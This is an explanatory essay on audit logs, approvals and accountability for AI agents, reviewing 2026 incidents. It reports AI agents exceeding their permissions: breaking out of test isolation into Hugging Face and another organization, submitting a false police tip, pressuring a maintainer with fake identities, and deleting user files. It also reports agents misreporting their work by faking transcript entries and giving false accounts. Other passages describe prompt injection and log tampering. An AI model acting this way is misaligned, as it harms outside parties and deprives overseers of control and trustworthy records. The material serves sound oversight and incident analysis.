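If the shop paid twice and both payments are recorded under approval A-83, the software reused one approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the particular action, because anyone who can write to the log can type a manager's name.

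A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues prove this for rules a program can test, such as "this tool requires prior approval". If no entry records approvals, the right conclusion about whether a $500 refund complied is "undecidable", and logging more events of the same kind doesn't help. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers checked existing agent logs against such rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The general rules the researchers could still apply flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

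The record must also include failed attempts. Suppose the manager refuses a $500 refund and the agent then pays $190, which needs no approval. The payment looks routine unless the log contains the refusal. Nian and colleagues found that existing tools rarely represent retries, approvals and handoffs as separate phases of a run.

The harness has to establish the source of each input itself. A customer could write "Source: shop policy database" at the top of an email, and a program that relies on this text would record the email as shop policy. In the study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one such planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by matching each tool result to the call that produced it.

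The table shows the finished entry, but writing it in stages is safer. If the harness writes nothing until the payment is complete, a crash can leave a payment with no entry. Shaw says that a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main standards body for the internet, requires a record before any high-risk action.

### A hash chain with one altered entry

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and the function's designers intended that nobody could find a different text with the same one. In a hash chain, each digest covers the new entry and the previous digest:

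*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the text of entry *i*, *hᵢ* is its digest, and ‖ means joining the two pieces end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h₀*. The software has to write every entry in one fixed format, because an extra space would change the digest.

Suppose the shop logs the refund in three entries, and an employee later changes the second to hide a double payment. The digests here are invented and much shorter than real ones:

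| Entry | Text | Stored digest | Digest recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes $500 on order 4417 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Manager approves ~~one payment~~ two payments | b04d | 3e88 |
| 3 | Payment service confirms $500 | 92fa | d51c |

Anyone who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch at entry 2. Entry 3 no longer matches either, although its text is unchanged, because its digest depends on entry 2's digest.

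The employee could also replace the stored digests with 3e88 and d51c, and the altered chain would then pass every check. Recalculating a few digests takes almost no time. The change is detectable only if someone else kept a copy of 92fa or if the entries are signed with a key that the employee doesn't have.

Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If the employee removes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still match. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) confirmed this weakness by testing a signed log. Checks detected altered entries and forged signatures but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

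A Merkle tree protects a batch of entries with one digest. With four entries, the program combines the digests of entries 1 and 2 into one digest and those of entries 3 and 4 into another, then combines these two into a root. A change to any entry changes the root. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the batch, the shop needs only entry 2, the digest of entry 1 and the combined digest of entries 3 and 4. In a batch of 100 entries, the proof takes seven digests, so the shop could show the customer's bank one refund and keep the other 99 entries private.

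Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the final entry both times. A hash chain combined with Merkle trees detected all twenty changes. Neither method could detect a shop that kept two complete logs and showed one to the customer and the other to the bank, because each log was internally consistent. Detecting this required a Merkle root stored where the shop couldn't change it.

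The Agent Flight Recorder publishes these roots on a blockchain. The researchers estimate that publishing one root for every 100 entries costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Blockchain fees vary a lot, so these figures are only a rough guide. The researchers consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and recommend a public blockchain only when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral record keeper. A blockchain seems excessive for a coffee machine, so the shop could email each day's root to its outside accountant instead.

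### Missing entries and dishonest operators

A valid chain doesn't show that the log is complete. Shaw tested completeness in Oathpost, software that decides whether an agent may make each tool call. Oathpost saves its decision to a database before it answers, and returns an error if it can't save. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, frozen programs, cut connections and full storage. A separate program then compared the answers clients had received with the log. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, no answer was missing from the log.

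Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each save before writing it to disk. Over five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every chain still passed verification. If one of those decisions had allowed a refund, the shop would have paid it with no record of who authorized it and no sign that an entry was missing.

The log can also contain actions that never happened. In the main tests, Oathpost recorded 287 decisions whose requests got no answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the agent's two-second limit. A recorded "allow" therefore doesn't prove that the shop paid the customer unless the record also includes the payment service's confirmation.

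Saving first took about 45% of the server's time for each decision. On Shaw's laptop, one customer organization could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays became too long, which is plenty for a shop's refunds. By default, Oathpost lets a call go ahead when the decision service is unavailable and notes the gap, so Shaw's finding that no call ran without a recorded "allow" applies only where the operator has chosen to refuse calls in that case.

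Some calls may also bypass the recorder. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that intercepts tool calls from 14 agent frameworks, holds risky ones for a person to review and keeps a signed hash chain of the decisions. The program blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. But if an agent calls a service directly instead of through the library the program monitors, the call is neither checked nor recorded.

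An agent may also be able to destroy the log. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, hidden instructions in a customer's feedback lead the model to request a database command that deletes the `audit_log` table. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. The log therefore belongs in a separate store, out of the agent's reach.

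None of this stops a dishonest operator. A shop could write "manager approved" when nobody had, and a hash chain would preserve that entry as well as a true one. Shaw assumes an honest operator. Shaw also found that the newest entries, sometimes several hundred, were not yet covered by a signed checkpoint, so an administrator could have deleted them unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that nobody can trust new entries after an attacker has taken over the computer that writes them. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which code it is executing, but haven't built this.

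The best check is probably to compare the log with someone else's records. Shaw's test found the seven lost decisions because the clients had kept their own lists. The shop's accountant could likewise find payments missing from the log by comparing it with the payment company's monthly statement. This works less well for an agent that only reads files, since there may be no outside record of what it read.

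### Recording what enters and leaves the context

The payment itself may be easy to document. It is harder to explain why the agent made it, because the cause may be a summary or a saved note from days earlier. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose an entry for every transfer of information between the places where an agent's information lives. They distinguish eight kinds:

| Transfer | What happens | What to record in the shop |
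|---|---|---|
| Observation | Outside content enters the prompt | The email's digest, and that it came from a customer |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | Which version of the refund rules the model received |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older text | Whether the summary kept "never refund above $500" |
| Memory write | The agent saves a note | Which message the note came from |
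| Consolidation | The harness merges notes | Whether "the customer claims" became "shop policy" |
| Action | The agent changes something outside | The payment, its approval and the number of uses |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Which files, notes and model cache it restored |
| Delegation | One agent passes work to another | The task and permissions passed on |

A program can run most of the related checks, such as comparing digests, without a language model. Checking the meaning of summaries and the authority of saved notes still requires a language model.

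To test the design, Shah and Kathrotia generated 240 runs. Half were harmless and included compactions, rollbacks and approved privileged actions, meaning actions that need special permission. The other 120 contained faults from six groups of 20, such as a false source label, a dropped instruction or an approval used again after a rollback. The table shows how many violations each type of log revealed, and how often it identified the exact step where the fault began:

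| Log | Violations found | Harmless runs flagged | Correct step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The ordinary spans flagged so many harmless runs because, without a lasting record of approvals, approved privileged actions looked unauthorized. The tool log avoided this but missed faults that began in memory, in a summary or during a rollback. The full version did better than the version without a model only because it also caught dropped instructions that the summary had paraphrased.

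The 98.3% figure shows that the records contain enough information to find these faults, but it is weak evidence of how many faults they would reveal in a real company. Shah and Kathrotia injected the faults themselves, and the six groups of faults closely match the fields they had chosen to record. Ordinary spans could not show a reused approval because they have no field for how many times the agent used an approval. The researchers also note that nobody has measured how well the model-based check for dropped instructions works on real failures.

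The storage and delay measurements are more likely to carry over to other systems. An entry used 524 bytes on average, and median delays ranged from about 12 microseconds for context assembly to 82 for compaction. An agent that makes a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte of entries. Those figures exclude the full texts that the entries refer to and the model calls needed to check summaries. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured similar overhead for the Agent Flight Recorder, at 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event.

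Structured fields also make a record easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one entry that showed a particular safety check. A text search returned that entry along with 78 wrong matches, while a search of the proper field returned only the right entry. The researchers chose the questions and compared their system with a plain text log, so a mature commercial tool might have come closer to its results.

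### Finding the step that caused a failure

Suppose the triage agent looks up the wrong customer's order at step 2, and the refund agent pays $500 to that customer's card at step 9. Every step in between is correct for that order. An investigator who looks only at the payment will blame the refund agent.

Failure attribution is researchers' term for the search for a failure's real cause. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, which here is step 2. Step accuracy is how often a method picks that step. Agent accuracy is how often it picks the right agent, which is easier because with only two agents, a coin flip would be right half the time.

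The standard test, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labeled the agent and step responsible for the failure in each run. Three early methods used a language model to read the log, and in 2025 the best of them found the right step in only 14.2% of runs.

Newer methods do better, and they mostly try to work out which steps depended on which. *DeFA* (2026), for example, traces a failure backward through a graph of these dependencies, and Shah and Kathrotia report that it was more accurate than the methods it was compared with. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reports that its method had the best step accuracy of those it compared on both parts of Who&When. The DeFA results combine the two parts, so the two studies don't show which method is better. In the error-propagation study, every method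 was still much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

Some of the scores are low because the test is strict. A method that picks step 3 instead of step 2 gets no credit, although it would send an investigator to nearly the right place. *FALAT* (2026) therefore also counts answers up to five steps away. *BLADE* (2026) withholds the correct answer to the task, which makes the test harder but more realistic, because someone investigating a real failure often doesn't know what the agents should have produced.

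Who&When is also small and old. Its runs came from agents using GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). A successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only those that then failed. This makes the cause of each failure much more certain than when a person judges it afterward, but inserted errors may be easier to recognize than the ones agents make themselves.

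Shah and Kathrotia's experiment suggests that missing information is a large part of the problem, although their 98.3% isn't comparable with the 14.2% because the logs and faults were different. When they removed the fields that link each piece of text to its source, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the approval and cache fields lowered it to 65.0%, and removing the comparison of texts before and after a rewrite lowered it to 83.3%. In the shop, a source link would lead directly from the payment at step 9 to the order lookup at step 2, so the investigator wouldn't need a language model to guess the connection.

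### Personal data, retention and hidden reasoning

The details that make a record useful are often personal. The refund entry leads to a customer's name, email, purchase and possibly photos of their kitchen. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the full texts in an encrypted store with restricted access, and putting only identifiers and digests in the log.

An ordinary digest doesn't hide a short value. If order numbers have four digits, anyone can calculate the digests of all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed digests, which nobody can calculate without a secret key.

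The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event's contents with a separate key. If an auditor needs three events out of a thousand, the shop can hand over only those three keys, and the auditor can use the Merkle tree to check that the contents haven't been changed. The system derives these keys from a single batch key, so a court that obtained the batch key could read everything in the batch.

A customer may also ask the shop to delete their data. Removing an entry would break the hash chain, so the shop can instead make its contents unreadable by destroying the keys. Deleting the event's own key isn't enough, because the system can derive it again from the batch key. The shop would have to encrypt the other customers' events with new keys, then destroy the batch key too. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European privacy law, since the remaining details might still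 identify the customer.

Deleting old logs on a fixed schedule can also cause problems. If the agent still uses a note from a conversation in March, the shop needs to keep that conversation to show where the note came from. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the source for as long as the memory exists, and laws set minimum retention periods for some systems. Text costs little to store. Records of agents that operate a computer through its screen cost much more, because a thousand full screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. The harness can save space by storing only the relevant part of the screen, which also captures less personal data.

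It is less clear whether a record should include the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log it, including plans that the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, arguing that reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, that it may contain private or proprietary information, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to store it. Often the shop can't log the full reasoning anyway, because the provider doesn't release it.

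Reasoning text can help an investigator. If the model wrote "the manager has already approved this" before any approval existed, the investigator would know to look for that claim in the customer's email. But the text may not reflect what caused the action. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming less informative as models solve more hard problems without it. The shop should label any reasoning it stores as the model's output and not treat it as proof of an approval or a payment.

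## What recent incidents show about approvals and records

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 105 of them, a problem with the user's review of the agent's actions was one of the causes. In 80 of those, the agent had automatic approval, so there was no real review. In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't show what the action would do. These add up to 111, so six reports involved both.

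Of the 290 reports, 158 describe harm done by an agent, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a flaw that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The researchers labeled the first 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its labels.

The uninformative prompts have the same weakness as the short descriptions in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the file contains. Automatic approval can also stay on after the task it was meant for. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

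User review was the least common of the three kinds of cause. Zhong and colleagues traced 218 reports at least partly to the harness and 168 to the model, and many had several causes. In 77 reports, the agent used shell commands to do things that the rules on its built-in tools didn't cover. In 28, the user's instruction had dropped out of the context, which is what Summer Yue thought had happened with her inbox.

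In reports that made clear whether and when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The true share who notice immediately is probably lower, since people can't report damage they haven't found. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the user couldn't fully recover the data.

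Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user then judges the result instead of guessing what a command will do. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. But a file system can't hold back anything the agent submits to another organization's website.

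### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told the agent never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't mention ordinary forms. The agent wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

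No person had to approve the submission. A rule in the browser tool could have blocked every form submission, but an approval request would have needed someone there to answer it, and this test ran unattended.

The tip did little damage because the police website stopped it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the site's records, labeled as spam, and that the site had never forwarded it. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the agent sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

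Anthropic had evidently kept a record of the run, since it could quote the tip and the agent's instructions. Police records confirmed the date and showed what happened to the tip. The delay came from the time taken to find and report the run. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, agents got around access limits or reached data that required payment. Anthropic judged that every case it had found had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organizations, partly at their request, and gave less detail than usual. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's account of the Philadelphia case with a police statement, but can't do the same for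 an unnamed agency.

### A maintainer who refused the code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious incident the same month, and a person stopped the worst of it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It didn't tell them to leave real people alone.

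AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

The maintainer wasn't part of any approval system that AISI had set up. Open-source projects routinely have a person review changes from strangers, and that person can read the code and take as long as they need. Anthropic's paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, were looking at one unusual prompt among many from a tool they were using. The maintainer was better placed to review carefully, but one refusal isn't enough to tell how often maintainers catch such code. AISI says that in several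 cases the margin was narrow because it depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Such monitoring might have caught the behavior sooner.

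AISI then reviewed all the runs using automated scans and expert readers. The records let it list the actions and contact the people affected. They were also more reliable than the public traces, because when someone challenged the code, the agent had edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed everything was part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside an independent report, reexamined the transcripts to study the model's behavior.

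### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had more warning and more time to act. Its agents were solving cybersecurity tasks in isolated environments, with no direct internet access and with some of the usual safeguards off. In July 2026, they got around the isolation and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

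| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't know how significant this was |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to the message board and the test behind it | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
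| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI shut down the service, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
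| July 20 | Evidence at the two companies matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the next day it told the public |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, after the first three warnings. On June 27, monitoring had worked and people had looked at the result, but they let the test continue. A better record could have changed that decision only if it had made the danger clearer.

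OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out new rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation using what it had learned about the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

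No person had to approve the agents' actions, but the agents sometimes asked one another for approval. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent reasoned that its instructions didn't cover unauthorized harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued. A harness that accepted approvals only from its own store of control data would have ignored that message.

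Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face worked out from its own records alone that OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

### What investigators could learn from 1,300 transcripts

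OpenAI also let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine the evidence during six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged.

The investigators used these records to give a detailed account of the attack. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The transcripts included the models' reasoning, in which agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. The investigators could also trace most messages to the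 agent that wrote them.

Even so, the records had gaps:

- **Times.** The transcripts showed roughly when each run started and ended, but not the time of each action. The investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.
- **Missing activity.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets had erased it. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.
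- **False entries.** In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as though they ran one command when they had run another. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

The false entries matter most for anyone designing an execution record. Even a record written by the harness can be wrong if agents can interfere with the part of the system that carries out their commands. Here the agents had interfered with it, and the transcript recorded a command that never ran. The agents in the transcripts METR examined thought the automatic scorer would read their transcripts, which gave them a reason to change what it would see, but they weren't trying to deceive people.

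The amount of material was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR gave much of the reading to agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It estimates this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The reading agents made mistakes, and one described a code change without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. METR says it is less confident in its findings than it would be about an incident small enough for people to read through.

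The investigation was also limited to seven questions agreed between METR and OpenAI, which didn't include whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether it had responded well. OpenAI could redact information that wasn't public, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The sequence of warnings in the table comes from OpenAI's own account, which METR didn't check.

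### An incident that the first search missed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and on July 30 announced three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems during an exercise.

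According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the test environment online. Nobody had set up an approval point for actions on real systems because nobody expected the models to reach any.

The search relied on the same kind of assumption. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search covered runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found another set of runs that had been online. One contained a fourth incident, from January, which means Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months.

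The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Because the reviewer was a Claude model, this search has some of the same weaknesses as METR's.

The first search would have been easier if the harness had tested the connection itself and noted in each record whether the environment was online. Anthropic then wouldn't have had to rely on what people believed about the setup. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic has since added, which checks for agents trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

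### Which safeguards were missing and which worked

| Case | Missing | Existed but failed | Worked | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | A block on submitting forms | Written instructions, which didn't mention forms | The website's spam label | Up to 81 days |
| AISI's test | Live monitoring of the agents; limits on internet use | The models' alignment training, which didn't keep them within the test's scope | The maintainer's review; a network alert | 3 days |
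| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Monitoring of the models' reasoning; a clear rule for stopping a run | Isolation; the responses to the first three warnings | The July 19 alert; matching evidence at two companies | 9 days from the first break-in |
| Anthropic's January incident | A check that the test was offline | The first search of the transcripts | Stored transcripts | About 7 months |

AISI and OpenAI found their incidents within days, after alerts about network or account activity. The January incident was found only months later, when someone reviewed stored transcripts. Complete records helped explain these incidents, but records alone didn't stop any of them.

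The four cases also provide little evidence about approval prompts, because none of the agents needed a person's permission to act. Only the open-source maintainer, who worked for neither AISI nor the model's developer, reviewed an agent's proposal and rejected it. Zhong and colleagues' reports are better evidence on approvals because many of the users could review their agents' actions.

### Why these cases don't show how often agents fail

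Zhong and colleagues counted reports rather than sessions. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and GitHub's Copilot in 28, but the difference could reflect how many people use each product, how much they let it do and where they complain. GitHub issues supplied 205 of the 290 reports. The collection also leaves out times when a user read a prompt, refused it and had nothing to report, so the 105 cases can't show what share of dangerous actions reviewers catch.

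Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks. The two figures aren't comparable, so their similarity doesn't show that skipping the checks makes no difference. The reports cover 13 products over two years, and more than a quarter of them describe flaws with no demonstrated harm.

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. This rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI had turned off safeguards and some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

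Anthropic's four incidents among 481 million transcripts don't give a useful rate either. Many of those agents may have had no way to reach an outside system, and the search was designed to find serious breaches, not to count smaller problems such as the false tip.

Most of these cases became public between July and October 2026, but that doesn't mean bad behavior suddenly rose in those months. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and one of the incidents it found had happened in January. All of these organizations had kept transcripts and chose to publish what they found. A company that keeps no records of its agents would have much less to search and might never learn that it had anything to disclose.

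## Why accountability is said to need state, approvals and records

METR could work out which agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept their transcripts. Some researchers argue that without such evidence, no one can be held accountable for what an agent does. For a run that lasts days, the argument extends to all three safeguards, so that accountability requires durable state and approval points as well as an execution record. Whether this is true depends on what accountability means.

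### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which is a person or an organization, and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a boss. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgment. The actor must also be able to face a penalty or some other consequence, though the forum doesn't have to impose one.

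Suppose the shop's owner asks the manager why a customer got $1,000 back for a $500 coffee machine. The manager is the actor and the owner is the forum. If the customer's bank asks the shop, the shop is the actor. The refund agent can write an explanation, but it can't be the actor because it loses nothing if the owner rejects that explanation.

Accountability overlaps with three other ideas:

- **Traceability** means that someone could follow the $500 back to the email that prompted it. Bovens says much the same about transparency, which gives a forum information but doesn't mean that any forum examines it.
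- **Legal liability** determines who has to pay or face a penalty under the law. The shop may owe money for an error that nobody can explain, and the manager may have to answer to the owner for a decision that broke no law.
- **Safety** concerns whether harm happens. A shop could explain a terrible mistake perfectly. Bovens likewise separates accountability, which looks back at conduct, from the wider idea of control, which includes orders and rules given in advance.

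### The argument in three premises

| Premise | Question about the refund | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for an action requires knowing what happened | Did the shop pay once or twice, and why? | Execution record |
| It requires knowing who authorized the action | Did the manager agree to this amount and this card? | Approval point |
| If the run stopped and resumed, it requires knowing that the resumed run did what that person authorized | Was Thursday's payment the one the agent proposed on Monday? | Durable state |

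*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, made part of this argument early. In its hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues therefore want at least one person or organization to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Their seven suggested practices include human approval for some actions, a ledger of what the agent did and a way to trace an agent to its user.

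*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies the kinds of visibility that overseers need. *Right to History* (2026) demands more, asking for evidence that lets people know what an agent did, prove it to third parties and check that the agent stayed within its authority. It objects that LangGraph's pause for approval leaves no verifiable history. Nian and colleagues (2026) state the requirement most bluntly: "No agent system can be accountable without auditability."

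The claim that accountability needs records is true by definition if a system counts as accountable only when an auditor can determine from the record alone whether it followed the rules and who was responsible, as Nian and colleagues propose. Bovens' definition is less strict, since a forum can also question witnesses or use someone else's records.

Durable state gets much less attention in these arguments. Neither Shavit and colleagues' seven practices nor Nian and colleagues' five conditions for an audit include saving and restoring runs. Shah and Kathrotia come closest to the third premise, because they say an operator must be able to determine whether a recovery restored a safe state.

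### Knowing what happened

The first premise, that accountability depends on establishing facts, is hard to dispute. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a 2015 description by Olsen in which establishing facts and assigning causality come before judgment and sanctions. It is less clear whether the facts have to come from the agent's own log.

Nian and colleagues describe a method for estimating which agent wrote which part of a text without an execution record. While the agents write, the system slightly biases their choice of words in a way that an auditor with a secret key can later detect. In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, it was right only 22–24% of the time, compared with 0–4% for other methods. Someone must also set up the key in advance, and the method can't show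 whether a manager approved a payment.

Outside records are more useful for the shop, and for some claims they are essential. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a proof along these lines. Suppose the shop claims that a manager approved every refund over $200 in March, and the agent's log lists 12 such refunds with 12 approvals. The claim is true if those were the only ones, but false if the agent made a 13th without approval and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so nobody who reads only the log can correctly confirm the claim, even if the log is protected by signatures and hash chains.

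The claim is easier to disprove, because a single refund on the payment company's statement with no matching approval is enough, as long as the approval records are complete and someone other than the agent's operator controls them. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and false entries into agent harnesses' logs of their own activity. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

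Accountability does need state, approvals and records, but the execution record doesn't have to be a single log, and the harness shouldn't be its only source. The case for a detailed harness log is stronger when someone needs to know why the agent acted, because a bank statement, for example, can't show which email the model read.

### Authority without a prompt for every action

Businesses hold people to account for many actions that nobody approved individually. A shop assistant can give a $20 refund without asking, and the owner can still demand an explanation. The same can apply to an agent with a spending limit. The second premise requires the shop to show where the agent's authority came from, and a written limit with a date and an owner's name could show this just as well as an approval could.

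Shavit and colleagues don't ask for approval of every action either. They describe the ledger as a lighter alternative that covers more actions without slowing the agent, and say that actions reviewed only afterward should be easier to reverse. One reason to require approval before a $5,000 payment is that the money may not be recoverable. In Bovens' terms, the approval point is then a form of control, and it contributes to accountability through the evidence it leaves.

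That evidence can be poor. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, a law firm's document agent emails an attachment to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's log records the click and the mail system records the delivery. But the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no permission for that recipient and attachment. The firm's policy required one, so the click doesn't count as approval, and the firm's claim that a person approves every external email with an attachment is false.

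Zhao concludes that an approval has to be tied to the exact arguments of the action and that a system outside the agent's control should record it. One approval can still cover a batch of documents. Neither the approver's click nor the formal permission can prove what the approver understood.

### Restarting and asking again

The third premise applies only to runs that stop and later resume. If the server fails on Tuesday, the shop could abandon the run, start again on Thursday and ask the manager to approve a new proposal. The manager would then be accountable for the new approval. This policy is reasonable if the agent hasn't yet paid anyone.

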